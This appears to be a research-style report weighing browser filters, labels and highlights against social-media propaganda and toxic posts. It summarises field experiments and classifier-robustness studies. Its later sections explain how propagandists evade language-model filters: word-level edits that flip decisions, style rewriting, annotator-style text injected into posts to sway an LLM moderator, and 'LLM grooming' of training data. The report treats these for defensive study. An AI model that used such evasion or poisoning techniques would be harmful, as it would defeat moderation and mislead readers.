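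The extension cut the share of toxic content people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%. After six weeks, a combined index of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control groups. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are.) On the underlying questionnaires, which doctors use for screening, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by about 1 point out of 27.

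The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12.1 percentage points; 31% of the sample had them at the start. Average scores are a better guide to the size of the harm, because a small shift in scores can push many people over a cutoff if they were already close to it. For comparison, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a trial in which four weeks' access to a mindfulness app improved a similar index by 0.46 standard deviations. The filter worsened average scores by about a third as much.

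The extension also hid a similar share of posts at random from some participants, to test whether any interference with a feed upsets people. Their mental health was no worse than that of people with untouched feeds. AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension* (2026) describes a follow-up test that compared normal hiding on Facebook with slower hiding and with none, and reports that neither the hiding nor the delay affected users' experience.

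The researchers attribute this to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Even in a nasty argument, people see that others are around and care about the same things, and they may learn what their friends are angry about. The loneliness figure is less certain than the main result because the researchers added the questions partway through, so fewer people answered them. When they included later answers from the earlier participants, the figure fell to 0.21.

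Other patterns fit the explanation. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from people they knew. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but almost zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. It appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, but hardly at all among independents. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because people weren't randomly assigned to have more friends or stronger politics.

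The researchers also used a language model to work out which party each toxic political post favoured. An attack on Republicans counted as favouring Democrats, and vice versa.

| Toxic political posts on | Favoured the user's own party | Favoured the other party | No clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| X | 44% | 15% | 41% |
| Reddit | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Among posts with a clear political side, about three-quarters on X and four-fifths on Facebook and Reddit came from the user's own side. In practice, a toxicity filter mainly hides posts from the user's allies, though people often imagine it as protection from their opponents. A Democrat with this filter would mostly lose insults aimed at Republicans.

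The experiment doesn't show whether people would have felt better if they had known about the filter, because all of the hiding was unannounced. Hidden posts disappeared and the ones below moved up, although hidden Facebook comments left the words "Deleted comment" behind. Participants with the filter were no more likely than others to report that their social media experience had changed.

In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026), people rated identical posts on a fictional platform, and half of them could choose to filter out toxic political content. Those given the choice were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the posts as *more* hostile than similar people who had no choice. Perhaps people who have asked for a clean feed are quicker to notice any hostility that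 remains. Asking for consent is a good idea for other reasons, but it might not remove the psychological downside of filtering.

The mental-health researchers suggest letting users set their own threshold, treating posts from friends more leniently, or putting a warning on toxic posts with an option to view them. They didn't test any of these. They measured only the people whose feeds they filtered, so hiding abuse may still benefit its targets. The researchers stress that their results are not a reason to abandon moderation.

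### Why did the larger study find no harm?

Stray and colleagues had fourteen times as many participants and found no effect on well-being. Differences in the software are unlikely to explain this, since three researchers worked on both studies and the teams built much of the equipment together.

A better explanation is that the two studies mostly tested different things. Only one of the five ranking algorithms deliberately moved toxic posts down, and the main result is an average over all five. If that algorithm had done as much harm as the filter in the mental-health experiment (0.15 standard deviations) and the other four had done none, the average would be 0.03 standard deviations. The study's effect on political hostility was about that size and barely reached statistical significance. A similar effect on well-being could easily have gone undetected.

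Participants in the larger study reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the groups who received added news or posts that defied party stereotypes. The group who had toxic posts moved down in their feeds didn't report a significant decline. So the decline probably came from the unfamiliar material, or from the posts it displaced, more than from moving toxic posts down.

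Moving posts down isn't necessarily safe just because people can still find them. On X, Piccardi and colleagues only moved hostile posts down, but participants saw 91% fewer of them, which is close to hiding them. Participants reported feeling less angry and sad during the experiment, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. That experiment lasted a week, covered only political posts and left ordinary rudeness alone. The mental-health experiment also removed toxic comments, where friends tend to argue, so its finding that people were lonelier a month later doesn't contradict the result from X.

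It is also unclear whether people get used to a filter. Symptoms in the mental-health experiment were still 0.13 standard deviations higher after twelve weeks, though fewer people answered that survey and the estimate is less certain.

The smaller study may also have overestimated the harm. Its margin of error runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, and more than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are missing from the main analysis. People dropped out at similar rates with and without the filter, so the dropouts shouldn't have created the effect, but they leave a small sample for such a surprising result. The harm is probably real and smaller than 0.15 standard deviations. Settling the question would take another large experiment that only hides toxic posts.

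The engagement experiment's survey found no significant effect on well-being, but only 384 people answered and the researchers warn against treating the result as definitive, so it can't settle the disagreement.

### What carries over to propaganda

Hostile posts and propaganda overlap. "Traitors in the statehouse sold our water to Big Tech" might well exceed a toxicity threshold of 0.33. One of the eight signs that Piccardi and colleagues looked for was a biased reading of politicised facts. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw a higher proportion of posts with this sign ended the study feeling colder towards the other party. A filter that moved down angry partisan propaganda would probably have some of the same effect, but there is no reason to expect it from a filter that caught the contractor's three calm sentences about water use.

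The loneliness result depends on who posts the propaganda. Hiding a cartoon posted by a fake "Ohio Mom of 3" shouldn't make readers much lonelier, because they don't know her. But propaganda often reaches people through someone they do know. If a cousin reposts the cartoon with an angry comment, the filter hides the cousin's comment too. This is a good reason for a filter to treat an unknown account differently from a friend, even when both post the same picture.

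A propaganda filter would probably also tend to hide posts from the user's own side. People mostly follow accounts they agree with, so much of the propaganda in their feeds is probably propaganda they like. They may also be slow to recognise it, as the early annotators of news articles were. A user who opened the list of hidden posts might find mainly posts from their own allies and conclude that the filter was biased, even if it had made no mistakes.

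In the group with random hiding, losing a small share of ordinary posts did readers no detectable psychological harm, so a filter that wrongly hides a few harmless posts may not hurt the person who installed it. The people who wrote the hidden posts might feel differently, but nobody surveyed them.

In these experiments, browser-side filters did not appear to reduce the toxicity of what platforms sent. In the engagement experiment, the average toxicity of the posts and comments sent was 0.064 for people with the filter and 0.063 for those without it. The mental-health experiment also found no significant difference after six weeks. Philipose had expected X itself to send fewer unwanted posts within a day or two, which now looks less likely.

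The largest gap in the evidence is the effect on beliefs, since propaganda is hidden to stop it from misleading people. In the mental-health experiment, the filter didn't lead people to think that discrimination was rarer or that others were more generous, even though it hid almost all the toxic posts. Stray and colleagues found that no algorithm improved people's knowledge of the news, including the one that filled up to 15% of the feed with reliable reporting. If months of added news don't make people better informed, hiding an occasional piece of propaganda probably won't either.

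The revenue problem may be milder for propaganda. Angry propaganda presumably holds attention as other angry posts do, but most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the data-centre campaign drew almost no engagement, so a platform would lose almost no revenue by hiding them.

### How much is there to hide?

Stray and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce exposure to misleading, untrustworthy or biased information may have small effects because most users don't encounter it. They cite five earlier studies as evidence that people see and engage with such information relatively rarely, and they chose to increase good content instead.

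Hostile political posts are much more common. They made up 10.6% of the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied, partly because the researchers excluded people who saw few political posts. The average participant viewed 158 posts a day, so about 17 would have been hostile.

Suppose that 1% of the posts in the same feed were propaganda, and that the invented filter caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other posts.

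| | Hostile posts on X | Propaganda at 1% | Propaganda at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target posts a day | 17 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Target posts removed a day | 15 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Legitimate posts hidden a day | Not reported | 7.8 | 7.9 |

Removing about 15 hostile posts a day raised people's ratings on a feeling thermometer by 2.1 degrees. If propaganda had the same effect per post, removing 1.4 propaganda posts a day would raise ratings by about 0.2 degrees, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. If 0.1% of posts were propaganda, the filter would hide one piece of propaganda and about 55 legitimate posts a week.

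Propaganda could be more common than misinformation because it doesn't have to be false. Averages can also hide large differences between people. On the Indian platform, users who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 38 in a month on their normal feeds, while those who had seen the fewest saw 10. In the engagement experiment, the filter also had its strongest effects on people who had seen more toxic content beforehand.

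The same may be true of propaganda. Thirty accounts posting about one county's water supply would barely change a national average, but they could fill residents' feeds in the week before a vote. A filter that is nearly useless to most people on most days might still matter to those residents if they had switched it on by then.

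## Do labels and highlights work better than hiding?

Researchers have mostly compared labels with no labels, and hiding with no hiding, so it is hard to say which works better. Labels make people less likely to believe a flagged post, but the effect is often small, and labels can also mislead readers about unlabeled posts. Most of the experiments used false claims or AI-made images, so they are only a rough guide to propaganda.

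### What a label can say

| Kind of label | Example | What the reader is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check | "False" | Reject the claim |
| Source rating | "This site scores 45 out of 100" | Look for the news elsewhere |
| Funding | "State-funded media" | Allow for the sponsor's interests |
| AI origin | "AI-generated" | Stop treating the picture as evidence |
| Technique | "Name calling: 'traitors'" | Judge the argument apart from the wording |

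Readers learn that a claim is wrong only from the fact-check. An "AI-generated" label on the Ohio cartoon would be accurate but almost useless, since nobody takes the drawing for a photograph. Readers would learn much more from a funding label, if the filter had data on who was paying.

*Processing of veracity cues* describes two theories of how people process a "false" label. In the Cartesian theory, people understand a statement before deciding whether it is true. In the Spinozan theory, people accept a statement as they understand it and need extra effort to judge it false. Experiments in the early 1990s supported the Spinozan theory, because people with little attention to spare were more likely to remember false statements as true than true statements as false. Someone scrolling through a feed also has little attention to spare, so a small label under a post may have little effect.

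### Labels for AI-made posts

The wording of a label affects how much it reduces belief in a post. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans each saw a social media post with a misleading AI-made image. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "false" and 0.27 for "manipulated". In the second, a label that called the image AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

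The plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites other researchers who found that engagement falls when posts are labelled, and notes that this could discourage people from admitting they used AI.

Every image in those two experiments was misleading, so the results don't show how labels affect honest posts. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Some participants saw "AI-Generated" labels and others saw none.

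| | AI-made image | Human-made image |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Labels helped: 84.9% judged it correctly with a label, 82.1% without | Labels made judgments worse |
| True claim | Labels made judgments worse | No clear change |

Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant. People seem to have taken an "AI-made" label as a sign that a claim was false, and no label as a sign that it was true. They did so even in a group where a third of the labels were wrong. Three-quarters of those who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

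True news with a realistic AI-made picture is still unusual, so the researchers had to rewrite captions to create enough examples. The effect on false claims with human-made images is more worrying, because old photographs with misleading captions are common. An AI label on one post could make a misdated flood photograph in the next post more convincing.

AI labels on text also reduce trust, but they may not change people's views on policy. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had written it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but support for the policy changed by only 0.02 points, well within chance. A propagandist trying to turn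 people against a water deal would probably accept a slightly lower accuracy rating if the post still persuaded as many of them.

The label reduced perceived accuracy much less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The label may have less effect as more people get used to AI-written text.

### Warned but still influenced

People can believe a warning and still be influenced by what it warns them about. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments. In one, Americans watched a video of a fictional local official apparently admitting to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

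| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| A version with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, with a warning that it was one | 0.62 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 1.29 |

The warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. Some of the remaining influence came from people who said they knew the video was fake. In the false-positive case (last row), a mistaken warning about a genuine confession removed about 36% of the confession's effect.

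Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and in a later experiment with a different video, a wrong warning had a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance. The official was also fictional, so participants may have treated the video as a clue to the story instead of as evidence. But a larger study supports the same conclusion. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested 1,250 people in Britain using a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning beforehand reduced the video's effect, but people who saw both still thought the politician guiltier than people who saw neither.

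This is an argument for hiding, since a video can't influence someone who never sees it.

### "False" labels and the posts without them

Fact-checkers' warnings have larger effects than most AI labels. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combines 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. On average, the warnings cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. The effects were smaller among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

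In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) gave 2,049 people warnings attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or AI. All four kinds reduced trust in false information, and the AI warnings worked slightly better than the rest. This is encouraging for automated filters, but the participants were responding to warnings on information that really was false.

These results come mostly from surveys, which, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* points out, measure what people say they would share, not what they do share. There is also some evidence from real behaviour. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that posts on X received fewer reposts, likes, replies and views once a user-written note appeared on them.

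The main side effect of these warnings is the implied truth effect. When some headlines carry a "false" label, readers think the unlabelled ones are more accurate than they otherwise would, perhaps because they assume somebody has checked them. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* credits the finding to Pennycook and colleagues (2020). The AI-label experiment produced a similar pattern with false claims beside human-made images.

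How much this matters depends on recall. Suppose a label cuts belief in flagged propaganda by 28%, and the filter flags 46% of the propaganda, which is about the recall of Vigil's detector on news articles. If people initially believed all the propaganda equally, belief in the unflagged posts would have to rise by 24% to cancel the benefit. With a recall of 10%, a rise of just over 3% would be enough. A filter that catches little propaganda can therefore do more harm than good even if all its labels are right.

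Pennycook and colleagues found that labelling true headlines "verified" solved the problem. A propaganda filter can't safely use the same fix, because a technique classifier would pass the contractor's three calm sentences, and a "no propaganda found" label would make them more persuasive.

### NewsGuard in real browsers

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested labels during people's normal web use. In May and June 2020, they randomly chose members of an American survey panel and offered them an incentive to install NewsGuard's extension. The extension put a green shield beside links to sites NewsGuard rated reliable and a red one beside links to sites it rated unreliable. Of those chosen, 95% installed it, and 80% still had it running in the last week. The researchers had survey answers from 3,337 people and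 browsing records for 968.

After three to four weeks, the labels had not measurably changed how often the average person visited reliable or unreliable news sites. People with the extension were just as likely as the comparison group to believe false claims about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter, and their trust in the media was no higher. These results are fairly precise, with all changes in news diet below 0.08 standard deviations and changes in belief below 0.03.

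One reason is that most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% hadn't visited any unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the news people read scored an average of 87.6 out of 100. Participants may also have seen few labels, because the typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The researchers couldn't record which labels appeared on anyone's screen.

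The exception was the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets. Their average score rose by 5.4% while the labels were working. It was up by 8.6% in the two weeks after 1 July, when NewsGuard began to charge and stopped showing ratings to people who didn't pay. That could mean participants had learned which sites to avoid.

It could also be chance. A tenth of 968 is about 97 people, split between those with the extension and those without. The researchers ran this unplanned analysis after the main results showed no effect, and they found no effect among older people, Republicans or people with poor digital skills. They call the result suggestive. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, went further, saying it showed that the ratings can help "the folks who need them most".

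None of these experiments tested labels for state-funded media. Like NewsGuard's shield, such a label describes the publisher and leaves the reader to work out what that means for the article. It probably wouldn't change what the average person reads much either. It might do more when readers don't already know who funds the outlet.

### Highlighting the technique

The developers of Apollolytics, the extension that highlights propaganda techniques, tested an early version, then called ClarifAI, in an online experiment. Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2024) explain in *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical* that the design draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and that the highlights are meant to interrupt the fast kind. The tool encouraged people to read more critically, and the researchers stress the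 value of its explanations.

Members of the same team then divided 506 people into five groups to test whether the benefit lasts (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*). One group read a news article with no help, and another first read an overview of 14 propaganda techniques. The other three used the extension, which highlighted suspect passages and added explanations, background facts or both.

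People using the extension scored higher on a critical-thinking questionnaire than those with no help. The published test statistics imply a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations with either explanations or background facts, and about 0.5 with both. But when they read a second article without the extension, their scores fell to the level of everyone else's. A week later, 424 people returned to read a third article, and the groups still didn't differ consistently.

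Even the gain during use is less certain than it looks, because the people using the extension read a different article from the comparison groups. The two articles were similar in length and difficulty, but one may have prompted more criticism. That could explain part of the gain and part of the later fall, which came when the extension users switched articles.

People who had used the extension also felt more aware of propaganda but were no better at identifying propagandistic statements. Similarly, in the 1930s, knowing the seven devices didn't reliably stop propaganda from changing people's attitudes. A highlighter that works only while it is switched on can still be useful, as a spellchecker is.

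It is unclear whether highlighting makes readers distrust accurate news, because Hoferer and colleagues didn't measure that. Another extension highlights fallacies, and *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) reports that one user worried people would assume unhighlighted text was fine. The paper also warns that readers may confuse a bad argument with a false claim. Readers of the Ohio caption could easily make this mistake, because "traitors" is name calling, but the legislators may still have made a bad deal over the water.

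Labels may reduce people's trust in all content, as some other kinds of warning have. Spearing and colleagues cite several studies in which general warnings about misinformation or synthetic media had this effect. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, reminding people that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49.

User studies often measure people's opinions of a tool, which is easier than measuring its effect on their judgment. Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) tested Aletheia, a browser extension that checks claims and explains its verdicts, with 250 people. They report that the study confirmed its usability and perceived effectiveness. But the AI-label experiment showed that people can like a tool that doesn't improve their judgment.

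### Labels compared with blurring, moving down and hiding

Researchers have directly compared different label wordings and warnings from different sources, but none of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to see the same posts labelled, blurred, moved down or hidden. In the table, "tested" means an experiment compared the action with leaving the feed alone, and "inferred" means the entry is a judgment based on related evidence or on how the action works.

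| | Label | Blur, with a click to reveal | Move down | Hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the flagged post | Fell by about a quarter for false headlines (tested) | Probably falls further, as some people won't click (inferred) | Unknown for propaganda | Unknown for propaganda |
| Exposure | Little immediate change (inferred) | Falls if people don't click (inferred) | Fell by 91% for hostile posts on X (tested) | Fell by more than 99% for toxic posts (tested) |
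| Autonomy | Reader sees the post and the reason (inferred) | Reader decides before seeing it (inferred) | Reader may not know (inferred) | Reader can't judge the post, unless there is a list of what was hidden (inferred) |
| Annoyance | 94% of NewsGuard users were neutral or positive (tested) | Probably the highest (inferred) | No significant decline in people's experience (tested) | Users were no likelier than others to notice a change (tested) |
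| Cost of a false positive | Readers doubt a true post (tested) | A click, and perhaps some doubt (inferred) | Readers may never reach the post (inferred) | Readers miss the post (inferred) |

Blurring could quickly become tiresome, though it looks like a good compromise. If a user sees 158 posts a day and 1% are propaganda, the invented filter would blur about nine, eight of them legitimate. Many users would probably start clicking through the blur without thinking, or turn the filter off.

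The bribery experiment allows a rough comparison of labelling and hiding. Hiding a video removes all of its influence, about 2.4 points of guilt for the fake confession and 2.5 for the real one. A warning removed 1.5 points for the fake and 0.9 for the real one. If doubting a true video is as bad as believing a fake one, hiding does more good than harm only when more than about 50% of the flagged videos are fake, and a warning only when more than about 37% are.

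The exact figures mean little with such small groups. The advantage of labels depends on readers giving less weight to the wrong ones, but people in the AI-label experiment tended to follow the labels whether or not they were right. A filter with 15% precision, like the one in the invented feed, would fall well below both figures.

Labels may also avoid the loneliness that hiding toxic posts seems to have caused. If a cousin reposts the Ohio cartoon with an angry comment, a label leaves the comment visible, so readers shouldn't feel as cut off. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could adapt the extensions from the hiding experiments to label flagged posts for some users, blur them for others and hide them for the rest, then ask everyone how they felt and what they believed.

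## How do propagandists adapt to a filter?

Propagandists reword the post, or they move it to an account, website or person that the filter doesn't flag. In laboratory tests, attackers with unlimited attempts can flip nearly every decision of a propaganda classifier by making small changes to the text. Known influence operations seem to have put more effort into changing who appears to be speaking than into changing the wording.

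### When a rewrite is worth the cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this contest as a game with two moves. First the developers publish a classifier. Then each author, knowing how it works, decides whether to change the text. Authors make a change only if they gain more from getting past the classifier than they lose by making the change. The developers want the classifier that will be right most often after everyone has responded.

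In an invented example, a filter hides every post that scores above 0.5.

| | Propagandist | Angry honest writer |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the post | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Reduction needed | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cost of each 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total cost | 4 | 2.5 |
| Value of being seen | 6 | 2 |
| Result | Rewrites the post | Leaves it, and it stays hidden |

Suppose a filter hides two posts with similar wording, one from a contractor posing as an "Ohio Mom of 3" and one from a real mother. The contractor, who doesn't care which words persuade people, can easily reword the fake post to get past the filter. The real mother would have to give up part of what she meant, so the filter ends up hiding only her post.

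The developers can plan for this by lowering the threshold to 0.4. The propagandist would then have to pay 6, the full value of being seen, and so would have no reason to bother. In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), gaming cut a classifier's accuracy from 81% to about 54%, where guessing would score 50%. A version that correctly anticipated the gaming scored about 80%.

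The lower threshold also harms honest people. The angry writer now needs 7.5 units of effort instead of 2.5 to be seen. Someone who finds it equally hard to change a post, and whose post scores 0.45, used to be visible and is now hidden. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the "social burden" as the average effort that deserving people must make to be accepted. It proves that, under broad assumptions about how much effort changes take, any classifier that beats the ordinary one by allowing for gaming also increases this burden. The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as the classifier gets harder to game. On social media, the people who find it hardest to adapt their posts might be those writing in a second language, or those who don't know that a filter exists. Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold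 between ignoring gaming and doing everything possible to stop it.

Language models threaten the whole approach because they make rewriting so easy. If lowering the post's score by 0.1 takes the propagandist 0.5 units of effort instead of 2, lowering it to 0 takes only 3.5 units, and no threshold will stop the post. To be hard to game, a filter must then use something other than wording.

### Small edits that flip the decision

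Researchers test classifiers by making small edits to a text until the classifier's decision changes. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) built a benchmark for such tests, called BODEGA, in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. One of its four tasks uses sentences from the SemEval-2020 propaganda articles. The researchers tried eight automatic editing methods, most of which replace words or characters, on four classifiers.

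A year later, six teams competed to do better on the same material. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, including those for a classifier that the organisers had trained on earlier successful edits to make it harder to fool.

| Test on propaganda sentences | Average tries per sentence | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| BODEGA, a fairly quick method | 76 | 72% |
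| BODEGA, the most successful method | 887 | 84% |
| 2024 competition, ordinary BERT classifier | 4,097 | 99% |
| 2024 competition, hardened classifier | 10,287 | 97% |

The BODEGA figures are averages over the four classifiers, and the competition figures are for the team that flipped the most decisions.

These numbers count flips in either direction. Only 29% of the sentences in the collection contain propaganda, so many of the flips made a clean sentence look like propaganda, which doesn't help a propagandist. But making propaganda look clean was no harder. When the BODEGA researchers tested only that, the best method scored just as well against BERT on a measure that combines flips with similarity to the original, and it needed about 100 tries instead of 962.

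The classifiers may capture little of a sentence's meaning. The program got a sentence complaining about "the hysteria of the left" past a small classifier by changing one linking word, although the loaded phrase was still there and any reader would have noticed it.

Larger models were more accurate but not reliably harder to fool. On a fact-checking task, the best attack on a model with 7 billion parameters scored 27% higher than the best attack on the much smaller BERT. Hardening a classifier did make it harder to fool. A standard editing method flipped 70% of BERT's propaganda decisions but only 32% of the hardened classifier's. The competition's strongest team still fooled the hardened model, but needed two and a half times as many tries.

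An edit helps a propagandist only if the message survives. In the competition, human judges found that the two highest-ranked teams had preserved the meaning of only 11% and 7% of the fact-checking claims they edited, often because they had changed a date or place. Two teams that mainly altered characters in ways readers hardly notice preserved the meaning of 99% and 96%, but one flipped only 31% of the hardened classifier's propaganda decisions and the other 40%. Propaganda may be easier than factual claims to edit without changing the meaning. BODEGA reports that none of the 20 best edits of propaganda sentences against its weakest classifier changed the meaning much. Propagandists also have more freedom than these tests allow, because they can change a sentence's meaning as long as it has the same effect on readers.

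Moderation systems have improved since then, at least for hate speech. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a newer moderation model resisted most attacks better than its predecessor, but several methods still often succeeded.

### Restyling the whole text

A language model can also rewrite an entire article in another style. Most of the tests concern false news or false claims, so they are only indirect evidence about propaganda. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of this work, concludes that attacks increasingly convey a deceptive meaning without the surface features that detectors look for.

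In *MPCG* (2025), language models rewrote false claims in the voices of different personas, and the F1 scores of common misinformation detectors fell by up to 35.6 percentage points. The first round of rewriting caused most of the drop.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three small open models released in 2023 and 2024 on news rewritten so that fake articles sounded like CNN or The New York Times and real ones sounded like tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level. On a collection whose unreliable articles include propaganda, one model's accuracy dropped from 87% to 37% under the worst version of the attack, well below chance. The models stayed about as confident as before, so hiding posts only when the model is confident would not have protected a filter from the attack.

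But a propagandist controls only the half of that attack that makes fake articles sound respectable. In separate tests of each style, objective and neutral rewrites did little damage. Sensational and emotional rewrites did nearly all of it, probably because they made true articles look fake too. This suggests that calm wording alone didn't help false articles much against these models, and that honest writers who sound angry may be mistaken for propagandists.

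Other evidence suggests that calm restyling can help fake news get past detectors. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, found that detectors tend to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. Singh, Goyal and Sharma also cite earlier work in which a neutral, authoritative style cut detectors' F1 by as much as 38%. Calm restyling probably works against some detectors and not others, depending on how much each has learned to treat emotional tone as a sign of falsehood.

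Tahmasebi and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model rewrite every article in a neutral tone before the detector judges it. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) similarly found that simplifying a text first reduced the success of its attacks on fact-checking systems. Both ideas make sense for a filter that judges claims, but they would defeat the purpose of a technique classifier because they would remove the loaded language it is meant to detect.

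Propagandists can make claims harder for automated fact-checkers to judge by adding persuasion techniques to them. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model add one of 15 such techniques to short claims without changing whether they were true. With a technique picked at random, accuracy fell by up to 17.9 percentage points, even when the checker was given the right evidence. Typos, synonyms, paraphrases and similar changes lowered accuracy by at most 10 points. When an attacker could try all 15 techniques and keep the most damaging one, accuracy on one dataset fell to between 13% and 16%. Manipulative wording did the most harm because it replaced concrete details with vague phrases, which made the relevant evidence harder to find.

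It helps to use both a technique classifier and a fact-checker, because propagandists then have fewer ways to word a claim that evades them. If they use calm, specific wording to get past the classifier, the claim becomes easier to check. They can make it harder to check with vague, loaded wording, but the classifier looks for such wording.

### Text written for the filter's model

If a filter uses a large language model, propagandists can add words to a post that are meant to influence the model's verdict rather than the reader's opinion. This is possible because the model receives both its instructions and the post as text. Older classifiers don't have this weakness.

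*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested four language models on hate speech by adding text, written in the style of a human annotator, that disputed the correct judgment. The strongest version mostly caused the models to label harmless posts as hateful. On one dataset, accuracy on harmless posts fell by an average of 69.7% from its original level, compared with 23.1% for hateful posts. Models that were good at moderation weren't necessarily good at resisting the added text, so a filter's ordinary accuracy score doesn't show whether it can resist such text.

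A filter's design can limit the damage. In Propasafe-Hybrid, text aimed at the large model might spoil the explanation, but it couldn't remove the highlight, because the small model controls that.

Propagandists may also be able to influence a model before anyone builds a filter on it. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which an operation floods the web with articles so that future models will learn from them. They point to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which repeats articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. If a model learned a false claim as fact from such articles, a filter that relied on the model's knowledge could fail to recognise the claim as false.

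### What influence operations have done

Real operators have had an easier option than carefully rewriting their posts: they can switch accounts or get other people to write or post for them. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. After Facebook and Twitter removed many of them, a network with links to the company appeared on Instagram and relied heavily on memes and text copied from real Americans. Facebook removed it in October 2019. In March 2020 the platforms removed accounts that people in Ghana were running for the Russians. That September, Facebook took down the pages of Peace Data, a supposed news site with invented editors. It had hired real freelance journalists who didn't know who was behind it.

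With each change, readers saw more authentic writing. By the time of Peace Data, a filter looking for odd phrasing or foreign authors would have found articles by real journalists. In 2024, US prosecutors alleged a further step, in which employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, channelled almost $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by popular American commentators.

Propagandists can also replace their websites. The Russian campaign Doppelgänger copied the sites of news outlets such as Le Monde and Der Spiegel at slightly different addresses. The US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains in September 2024, but registering a new one costs only a few dollars.

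In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied CopyCop, a related network that belongs to a pro-Russian operation called Storm-1516. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 sites that imitated news outlets. A language model had apparently rewritten existing articles with a political slant. On 50 of the sites, the published text contained traces of the model's instructions. In one article, the model had left in its entire checklist, confirming that it had condemned the French president, praised Vladimir Putin and removed references to other media.

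These operators could have used their tool to produce calm, well-sourced prose, but they didn't. Their articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative than those in the ordinary French press, and 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the press. A filter based on wording would have had many differences to detect. A detector also caught most of the propaganda that language models wrote for *When Agents Persuade*.

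CopyCop may have had no reason to write differently, because few readers use a filter that looks at wording, and the larger threat to a network like this is that somebody will identify its domains. If so, current tests on real propaganda overstate how well wording filters would work once they were popular. Or the operators may have valued the anger and accepted the risk of being filtered. We can't tell from the articles which explanation is right.

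### Adjusting to a rating

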